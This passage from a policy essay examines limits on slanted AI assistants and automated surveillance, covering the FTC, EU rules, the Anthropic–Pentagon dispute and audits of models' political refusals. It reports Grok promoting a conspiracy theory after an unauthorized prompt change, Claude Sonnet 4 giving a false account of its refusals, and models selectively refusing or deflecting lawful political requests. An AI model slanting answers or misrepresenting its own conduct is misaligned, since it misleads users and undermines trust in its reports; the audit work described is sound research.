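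In the proposal, the FTC also argues that Colorado's AI law pressures companies to alter their models' answers to suit the state's ideology, and that federal law overrides such state laws where the two conflict. But Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, and that the original required protection against algorithmic discrimination without expressly requiring any ideological bias. The two governments disagree about whether preventing discrimination is itself a slant, so it is hard to believe that either could write a definition of slant that both would accept.

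American free-speech law would probably stop Congress from ordering every assistant to be neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court reasoned that a government can't interfere with private companies' speech to get the ideological balance it prefers. Courts haven't settled whether an AI model's answers count as protected speech. If they do, free-speech law would help prevent the government from imposing a slant, but it would also protect an owner who chooses to slant his assistant in favor of a president he supports.

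### Disclosure instead of a definition

Supporters of neutrality rules can reply that nobody needs an official definition of neutrality. A law could make companies disclose how they steer their assistants, and people could choose among several assistants with different politics. Trump's order already lets vendors disclose their ideological judgments instead of removing them.

Under the FTC's disclosure proposal, a company has to tell users when it puts some other goal ahead of accuracy, so an official still has to decide which answer would have been accurate. A rule could avoid this by requiring every large provider to publish its system prompts and training goals, whatever they are. The government would then check only whether the publication was complete.

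Companies would resist disclosure because these documents contain trade secrets and could help people get around safety rules. Published goals also wouldn't reveal unintended slant, like that of the supposedly neutral model in Fisher and colleagues' experiment. Mitra and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily protect models from their owners' ideology because little is known about how private companies train them. Auditing the models' answers could catch some of the slant that disclosure wouldn't reveal.

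Even a complete disclosure may not protect the person using the assistant. The FTC seems to recognize this, since it wouldn't accept a notice in the terms of service. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the notice would have to be more prominent and persistent the further a company departed from what users expect. But in the autocomplete experiments described earlier, warning people about a biased assistant did little to reduce its influence. Disclosure would probably do more good by informing journalists, rival companies and opposition politicians, who could put pressure on the company over the slant. In an autocracy those groups are weak or absent, and an assistant that openly favors the ruling party would satisfy a disclosure rule.

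### The European rules

The European Union has a way to examine large assistants without defining what a neutral answer is. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, as a "very large online search engine". No AI chatbot had been in this tier before, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function.

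By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT creates, including those to elections, fundamental rights and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. An outside auditor will check the company's compliance every year, and breaking the rules can cost it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue.

OpenAI must first assess the risks itself, and the auditor and the Commission can then dispute its assessment. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, because the law protects civic discourse and lists media pluralism as a separate risk category. Approved researchers will be able to demand data from OpenAI. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to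 investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

The biggest gap is that the Commission designated ChatGPT for its search function, but many conversations involve no web search. A teenager who asks for help with a history essay may get an answer drawn entirely from the model's training. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* that the Commission can investigate related systems "where applicable", so the Commission and OpenAI may end up arguing about this in court.

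The size threshold leaves another gap. Only four of the EU's 27 countries have more than 45 million people. In a smaller country, a national assistant promoted by the government could stay out of the strictest tier even if every citizen used it. By contrast, the Commission supervises ChatGPT with Ireland's media regulator, so a national government that was taking over its own country's media would not control that supervision.

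The Commission also has to judge whether OpenAI has done enough about vague risks such as harm to civic discourse. This gives it some power over political content, though much less than the power to define truth. That power would be a serious weakness if people who wanted to entrench themselves gained control of the Commission.

The EU's AI Act contains a ban that appears to deal with indoctrination directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. A regulator who wanted to use the ban against a slanted assistant would have to show that:

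- the system used such a technique;
- it seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision;
- they made a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made; and
- the decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

An assistant that deliberately told opposition voters the wrong election date might meet all four conditions. A slight slant over several years would be much harder to fit under the ban. The persuasion experiments suggest that a government could get most of the effect by selecting true claims that favor one side, and a court might not consider that deceptive. Indoctrination also often changes beliefs without leading to any particular decision that a regulator could identify. Even if it did, the harm might be only that many people had become slightly less likely to vote against the government. The ban is useful against crude tricks but would probably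 miss most ideological slant.

### What companies promise

Companies can limit slant faster than governments can, because they already control training and system prompts. Princeton researchers Prem and Kshirsagar compared the published policies of the leading American providers before the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI has told its models not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in a particular direction. Anthropic trains Claude to make the strongest case for most viewpoints if asked, to use neutral terms, and to avoid volunteering political opinions. Google wants its tools to be neutral and to offer a range of perspectives.

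Prem and Kshirsagar found no election policy that covered the answers of Meta's assistant or Grok, and no separate policy for Microsoft's Copilot. They did not test whether any of the policies work. OpenAI claims that its GPT-5 models showed 30% less political bias than earlier ones, but it defined and measured that bias itself.

A company's promise to limit slant is only as reliable as the people who control the company. In May 2025 Grok began promoting the white genocide theory, which Musk had helped bring into the mainstream. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. If that is true, one person was able to change the politics of a widely used assistant without the company's permission. An owner could make such a change more carefully and leave it in place for years. Hickok notes that the documentation xAI eventually published for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but gave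 no meaningful detail about what the company was doing to reduce it, and that the later document for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias".

Published rules still help, because employees can cite them when a manager asks for a slant, and customers and reporters can check the assistant against them. In the United States, a regulator may also be able to punish a company for deception if it breaks its published rules. This gives companies some reason to promise less, but the FTC's proposal reduces the problem by counting implied promises as well as explicit ones.

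A company would usually break its promises for money or out of fear. A government can offer contracts, threaten an investigation or close a market, as in Turkey. A company that resists alone may lose business to one that complies.

### Competition and foreign models

If several companies offer good assistants, no single owner or government can easily slant them all. Competition doesn't require an official definition of neutrality, and regulators can support it by making it easier for new companies to enter the market. For example, under an EU decision of July 2026, chatbots with a search function can qualify for access to Google's search data, according to Search Engine Journal.

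Competition is best at correcting faults that customers notice. People leave an assistant that is slow or often wrong, but most participants in the writing experiments didn't notice that their assistant was biased. Some people who do notice a bias will choose an assistant because it agrees with them. This protects a country against a single official doctrine, but it doesn't give anyone a less slanted assistant.

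Even ten assistants could also share a slant if every large company trains on similar data and wants the same government contracts. Price competition might favor an owner who cares more about influence than profit, because he can afford to give his assistant away. xAI charged $0.42 per agency, but OpenAI also charged the government only $1, so xAI's low price doesn't show that Musk was putting influence ahead of profit.

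Mitra and colleagues think decentralization could be important but is not enough, because a decentralized system tends to reproduce the inequalities of the society around it. They want marginalized communities to help design and govern the platforms. That would make it harder for a single owner to capture them, but a community can have its own slant. Mitra and colleagues also openly reject neutrality between oppressors and the oppressed.

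People in autocracies could escape a slanted national assistant by using a foreign one. Their government can block it, and so can the country that supplies it, as the United States briefly did with Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Chen and Yang's experiment in Beijing suggests that even without a block, access alone would have little effect. An assistant might have more effect than a news site, because people would have a practical reason to use one that was better at coding or English homework, and they would come across uncensored answers without looking for them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

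Open-weight models are harder to block. Someone who has downloaded a small one can run it on a laptop without an internet connection, and the supplier can't switch it off. But someone has to release a good model first. Global Voices notes that Chinese developers build the party's censorship into their models from the start, so a developer in Kenya or Indonesia who builds a product on one may pass the censorship on to users outside China. The developer can retrain the model to remove the censorship, but has to know it is there and think removing it is worth the expense. A government can also retrain the model to add its own slant.

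### Where outsiders can make a difference

In established autocracies, outsiders have almost no influence over what a national assistant tells citizens. They have some influence over the models that autocracies export, because foreign developers can retrain those models or choose others. They can also press foreign companies not to accept a ruler's political demands as a condition of entering his market. Neither approach would do much for someone in China who uses only Chinese assistants.

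Outsiders have far more influence in democracies, and they will soon have several chances to use it. Researchers can seek data on ChatGPT once its new European duties begin in January 2027. xAI's 18-month contract expires around March 2027, and OMB wants agencies to add the neutrality terms before extending any existing contract, so critics of Grok will have a specific decision to contest. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it, which gives campaigners a chance to argue for independent testing and published system prompts. These opportunities depend on courts, regulators and officials still willing to defy the government. Where those checks are weakening, a disclosure rule is safer than a neutrality rule because a future government could do less damage with it.

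How much a company can be pressed to limit its assistant's slant depends on its owner. If the company has published rules, staff and large customers can press it to follow them, and a competitor's better record may shame it. They can do much less about an owner who wants the slant, controls the company and doesn't need the money. In the United States, free-speech law may prevent the government from stopping such an owner, which would leave that to rivals and people who expose what the owner is doing.

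## Can automated surveillance and enforcement be limited?

To automate repression, a government needs data about people, systems to analyze it, legal authority (or at least no law in the way) and something that can arrest or shoot people. Different organizations supply these, so outsiders have more places to intervene than they do with a slanted AI assistant, where one company or ministry can decide the answers. But a government blocked in one place can often find another way. It may be able to buy records it can't collect, or look for another supplier if one refuses a job.

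### Collecting and buying data

Because of a 2018 Supreme Court decision, *Carpenter v. United States*, American police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But they can often buy similar information from data brokers, which collect location and browsing records from apps and advertisers and sell them to customers that include government agencies. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) points out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Most of these records reveal little individually, but AI could combine them into a full picture of each person's life across the whole population.

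Congress would have to close this gap. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never voted on it. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own agencies in 2025, but a state can't bind the FBI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation was still urging Congress to act in September 2026. It argues in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that without a statute, Americans' privacy depends on which surveillance jobs private companies happen to refuse.

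Agencies can also get data without buying it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems that governments use for policing, welfare, transport and war. One comes from Flock Safety, an American company whose license-plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. Many of its customers are businesses and homeowners' associations, which own what their cameras record and face weaker oversight than the police. When these customers share their data informally, federal agencies can get around state laws on license-plate data. A ban on buying data would therefore also have to cover data shared for free.

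Governments also reuse records they already hold. Moscow introduced Sfera, the facial-recognition system on its metro, as a convenient way for passengers to pay. The system draws on passport and public-service databases. By 2022, the police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Police arrested some past protesters ahead of big holidays, when no protest had begun.

Sania and colleagues recommend strict rules on sharing data between agencies and limits on how long they keep it. Deletion is especially valuable in a democracy whose checks are weakening, because a future government can repeal a ban on searching old records but can't search deleted ones.

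### Selling surveillance systems

A government that can't build surveillance systems can import them. A study published in March 2026 reported that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. That total doesn't measure how many opponents the systems have helped to catch, but the purchases could matter a great deal in countries without a network of local watchers like China's.

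Countries can try to stop sales of surveillance technology by vendors that are based there or use their technology. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List over repression in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. American firms then needed a license to sell them technology. This made some components harder to get, but the companies could still sell cameras to other governments, and they kept the Chinese police as customers. In 2021 the department listed NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware. A listing is more dangerous to a company like NSO, which has no comparable home market and relies more on foreign technology and finance.

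The European Union's 2021 export rules let governments require a license for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression, even if the product isn't on the EU's control list. But the rules define this technology as equipment specially designed for covert surveillance, so a street camera with facial recognition may not qualify because it is in plain view.

Export controls work best when few companies make a product, which is also the reasoning behind controls on AI chips. Many companies now make facial recognition, so a government that a European company turns away can go to a Chinese or Russian one. A refusal therefore mostly means delay, a higher price or a worse system. The buyer's own courts and legislature can do more if they are still independent. For example, they can insist on a privacy law before the government signs the contract and make it publish what it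 is buying.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

AI companies can write limits into their contracts. The most revealing test of this is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began as a negotiation over two exceptions and was still in court in November 2026.

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Amodei says it was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment*. But Anthropic's terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

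Amodei gave different reasons for the two exceptions. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, though he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought AI models weren't yet reliable enough and proper oversight didn't exist. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense and offered to help make them more reliable. So even if the Pentagon had agreed to both exceptions, the one for weapons might have lasted only until the models improved.

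In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei said officials had threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest. He pointed out that these threats treated Claude as both dangerous and essential.

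Anthropic was trying to prevent the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But restricting AI to lawful uses is a weak limit when the law lets agencies buy records about millions of people.

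The Pentagon's side has a good argument. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military can't plan around a critical system if its vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Voters also choose the government, not Amodei. If every contractor added its own moral rules, the military might find out mid-operation that one of them objected.

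On February 27 Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The formal decision followed on March 3. The label, previously associated with foreign adversaries, let the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

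### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it claims the same two red lines as Anthropic and adds a third, against automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. Yet its contract allows the AI to be used for "all lawful purposes". The clause on weapons forbids the AI to direct them independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control, the clause would seem to forbid very little.

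OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the two sides signed it. The published text specifies a version for only one policy, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that readers who examined the relevant law found wide loopholes and many rules that the Pentagon can change whenever it likes. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance misleading at best.

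On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a stronger clause to their contract. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, and OpenAI says that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. This partly closes the gap Congress has left, but only for one vendor and one customer. The clause covers only intentional surveillance, and a contract with the Pentagon doesn't bind the police or the immigration authorities. OpenAI relies on its own filters, cloud-only access and security-cleared staff to catch violations, though The Intercept (2026) complains that the company has offered the public no proof of the limits it claims. It is also unclear how much a vendor can see of a customer's classified work.

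### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*). The Pentagon's correspondence hurt its case. Open Magazine reports that the day after officials had apparently settled on the designation, one of them told Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

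Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticize the government in public without being punished for it. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. As EFF notes, she also left open whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are protected speech.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person". The majority therefore held that the Pentagon didn't have to show hostile intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy.

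The evidence of risk was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent.

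National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that, after the ruling, the government could use the same power against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. The ruling could also discourage AI companies from training models to refuse illegitimate orders, as Anthropic says it trains Claude to do. If a model's refusals count as evidence against its maker, a company that trains its model this way may lose government business when the model refuses as intended.

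On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

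On November 20 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that would be much broader than the two exceptions Amodei described.

### What a vendor's refusal can achieve

Anthropic's refusal did not leave the Pentagon short of AI. OpenAI was ready immediately, and the Pentagon reportedly made further agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI and others for sensitive military work. A government needs only one capable vendor to say yes. Suppose five companies could do a job and each had an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others:

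chance that all five refuse = 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

The real chance could be lower, because punishing one company frightens the rest. Anthropic says the blacklisting has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It could absorb that loss, since CNBC put its value at almost $2 trillion when it went public on November 19. A surveillance company that sells mainly to the police couldn't afford to make the same choice.

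The refusal did some good by turning a private contract negotiation into a public argument about surveillance, and it probably made it harder for OpenAI to sign a contract that left out purchased data. A vendor's terms can cause delay and alert the public, but they are a poor substitute for a law that applies to every vendor.

### Limits on police and intelligence agencies

The European Union has such a law. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned several uses of AI that would help automate repression:

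- Police may not use facial recognition or other biometric identification on people in public places in real time. There are exceptions for finding missing people and the victims of certain crimes, preventing terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes.
- Nobody may use AI to score people on their social behavior or personal characteristics if the score leads to unjustified harm, or to harm in an unrelated part of life.
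- Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.
- Nobody may build facial-recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

Police can use an exception for real-time identification only if national law allows it and a judge or an independent authority approves. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

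Each ban has gaps. The ban on real-time identification covers searches after a short delay, but searching yesterday's footage falls under looser rules. A ruler who wants to punish protesters can easily wait a day, and the Chinese and Russian police described earlier identified many people afterwards. The ban on crime prediction depends on the word "solely", so it doesn't cover software that helps an officer assess facts already linking someone to a crime. In 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and let its police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Critics said this broke the AI Act, but whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police compare the pictures.

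The Act's largest gap is its exemption for AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A government that wants to monitor an opposition movement can call it a security threat and assign the work to an intelligence service. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data has a similar exemption, which Sania and colleagues describe as a major gap in accountability. Unlike Russians, Europeans can still challenge a false claim of national security in court, but this protection depends on the courts remaining independent.

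A law that covers only AI can also miss some of the worst abuses. IJOP, the police platform used to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang, has advanced AI in its cameras, but investigators found that it uses simple fixed rules to select people for detention. A ban on AI-based prediction might not cover those rules. It makes no difference to detainees whether machine learning or a checklist was used to select them, so a law should focus mainly on the decision to detain and less on the software.

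The United States has no federal equivalent of the European bans. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of the military for domestic law enforcement but does not cover civilian agencies. Some cities have set their own limits. San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019, but its officers were later found to have asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. Britain has no specific law on live facial recognition, only a patchwork of recommendations. Sania and colleagues cite independent auditors who found that police using the technology from vans had wide discretion to decide when its use was proportionate.

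### Requiring a person to authorize force

A law or a military rule can require a person to approve a machine's use of force, so that someone can still refuse. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for realistic tests and for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in their use. Open Magazine points out that the wording is deliberately flexible and doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The directive is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

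Even a strict requirement for human review can become a formality. Israel's military used a system called Lavender to recommend suspected militants in Gaza as targets. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, about one in ten identifications was wrong, and analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male. At that rate, one analyst could approve 180 targets an hour. The military says its analysts verify that each target meets the criteria in international law.

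Human enforcers restrain a ruler because he needs thousands of them and can't be sure they will all obey. If the law requires only a human decision before each use of force, he can comply by using a few loyal officers who approve everything. A useful rule would spread authority among more people. It could limit how many machines one officer may command, require a second approval from outside the chain of command, and protect anyone who refuses. It would also have to cover arrests and detention, since a government can carry out a great deal of repression without killing anyone.

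Rules for soldiers may not cover the police. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, bans tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for domestic riot control. A treaty on autonomous weapons could easily make the same exception, even though a ruler's own citizens most need protection from his machines. National and local legislatures would then have to restrict police use themselves.

Automated enforcement may be easier to limit now than later, because few police forces yet depend on armed robots. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after a public outcry. The reversal did not take away equipment the police were used to or end any company's existing contract.

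### Restricting uses without banning the tools

The main objection to all these limits is that governments have good reasons to own the tools. Facial recognition can find a kidnapped child, license-plate cameras can find a stolen car, and Ukraine uses partially autonomous drones to defend itself. A general ban would give up these benefits and would probably be lifted after the next serious crime or when war broke out. Most of the systems that Sania and colleagues studied were officially for public safety, and they often followed a security crisis.

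Restricting specific uses addresses much of this problem. A judge can approve a facial-recognition search for a murder suspect but refuse one for everyone at a demonstration. The law can allow an army to use autonomous missile defenses but prohibit it from using autonomous weapons against its own population. These restrictions mostly add time and paperwork to ordinary policing, and an emergency procedure like the European one reduces the delay.

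But a rule about use restrains only a government that follows it. A government can use the same cameras to search for a kidnapped child and then for protesters, without installing anything new. This is a strong reason to limit how agencies build the systems too. In their comparison, Sania and colleagues recommend limits on data sharing, safeguards inside the software, and performance standards set before a trial begins. Some of the specific rules in this table go further than theirs.

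| Feature | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Records pooled from unrelated agencies | IJOP combines medical, utility and location data | Separate databases, with a court order for each transfer |
| Civilian system open to the police | Moscow's metro payment system identified protesters | No routine police access, and early deletion of images |
| Search logs that nobody can audit | Flock users give vague reasons for searches | Software that refuses a search without a valid case number |
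| Human review too quick to matter | Analysts reportedly checked Lavender's targets for 20 seconds | A minimum review time and a limit on cases per reviewer |
| Labels for ethnic groups | Cameras in Xinjiang flag people as Uyghur | No such category in the software |

Officials formally dismantled only one system, SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. Lavender is reportedly no longer in use, and the other four systems were still expanding. Tests found that SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who weren't Dutch citizens, and that it performed worse than the city's existing method. Because the city had measured this, officials could justify stopping. The example is encouraging, but it was an easy case because the city wanted a fair system, invited outside scrutiny and wasn't trying to watch its opponents.

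Six cases can't show how often such rules succeed. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public information in English, and they studied features that enable repression, leaving preventive features for later work. But they found the harmful features in democracies as well as autocracies, which is useful for lawmakers in democracies, who can change the design of their own police systems but have almost no say over IJOP.

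A determined ruler could eventually undo the design rules too, but he would have to connect databases, rewrite software and retrain staff. That would take longer than repealing a law and require help from many more people. Some of them might refuse or talk to a journalist, and the courts and the opposition would have more time to respond.

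## Which limit can outsiders verify?

Outsiders can check a limit on slanted AI assistants more easily than a limit on surveillance, as long as the slant shows up in ordinary answers. Anyone with an account can question a public assistant as often as they like and publish the answers, but nobody outside the police can search a police database. This advantage is much smaller if the assistant answers each user differently or if its owner has deliberately hidden the slant.

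### How to audit an assistant

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant protects a particular ruler. She could find out in four steps:

1. Write a set of requests, such as one for a flyer criticizing the president, and make matching versions in which only the country, leader or party changes.
2. Translate the requests, because an assistant may answer differently in the ruler's language.
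3. Send each version several times in separate conversations, because answers vary by chance.
4. Score the answers for refusals, missing facts and tone. Another AI model can do most of the scoring while people check a sample.

If the assistant writes a flyer about one president but refuses to write the same flyer about another, a general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain the difference.

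The smaller the gap, the more requests she needs. If the assistant refuses 34% of requests about one leader and 14% about another, about 70 requests per leader give her an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 15% and 10%, she needs about 700 per leader, though sending that many still costs little.

### Who the models won't criticize

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. In March 2026, the Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, including Meta. It chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It used seven kinds of request, including a protest flyer,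 a satirical limerick and a yes-or-no opinion on whether to support the government, and aimed them at four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. The Board sent each request to each model five times and collected 13,524 responses.

The models refused 34% of the requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries, compared with 14% for the other countries. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where none of the restrictive countries' laws apply. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. It sometimes replied that it wouldn't make such material about any political leader, which was false, as the Trump and Charles flyers show. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer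 or limerick, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups of countries.

These refusals don't prove that the models favor the rulers. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer places. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to protest in the restrictive countries, but they often cited the danger to protesters. A developer who wanted to keep users from getting arrested could produce the same refusals as one who wanted to please Beijing. The Oversight Board says it can't tell what caused the pattern. Taiwan is also hard to explain, because it protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

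The scoring was reliable. The software that sorted the answers into refusals and compliance agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390. But companies update their models often, so an audit from March may not describe the assistant people use in December.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tried to measure omissions as well as refusals. They asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had removed from Chinese social media. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models.

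To find omissions, a researcher has to know what a good answer would contain. For example, Pan and Xu required an answer about Gao Yu to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers completely missed the key facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model said that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, was a Japanese scientist. Many users would catch that mistake, but they would be less likely to notice that an answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall when it explained that the government manages the internet lawfully.

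The difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain the gap. Still, the two groups differ in many ways besides the government their developers answer to.

A better test keeps the model the same and changes only the country. Liu, Yu and colleagues did this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), using 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent politics. The Chinese model Kimi supplied a practical plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but when they changed the city names to Chinese ones, it refused and pointed the user toward official channels. Across four Chinese models, the refusal rate was 86.1% for requests about China, 24.0% for the same requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5% for an invented country.

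The Chinese models refused 23.6% of requests to express support for the government, but 53.7% of requests to mobilize people in support of it. Researchers have found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship, which targets collective action more than criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. In a separate test, three of the models correctly classified 95% of such criticism as not mobilizing people, so their refusals weren't caused by mistaking criticism for mobilization.

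Liu and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in American models, which refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. They also found that the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests. With only four models in each group, though, a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. An auditor learns more by giving the same model two requests that differ by one word than by ranking models from different countries.

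### How the language and questions change the result

An audit that counts only refusals can miss deflection, a more polite form of control in which a model might send the user to official channels or surround a little help with qualifications. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, deflections made up 23% of the political answers, compared with 2% in English. An auditor who doesn't read Chinese well could easily count them as help.

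American models' answers can also change with the language of the question. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that people don't generally consider it one. In Chinese, it said the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the chatbots. State media in the training data could also produce a slant, so finding one doesn't prove that a government intended it.

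The choice of questions matters just as much. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several models from July to September 2025 and recorded refusals in only 2.7% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers, whereas Pan and Xu had found a rate of about 36%. The studies' methods also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since Pan and Xu chose topics that censors were known to care about. A company could get a reassuring score by asking a broad set of mostly harmless questions, so that answers to the few that matter to the ruler barely affect the result.

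### What the companies' own tests show

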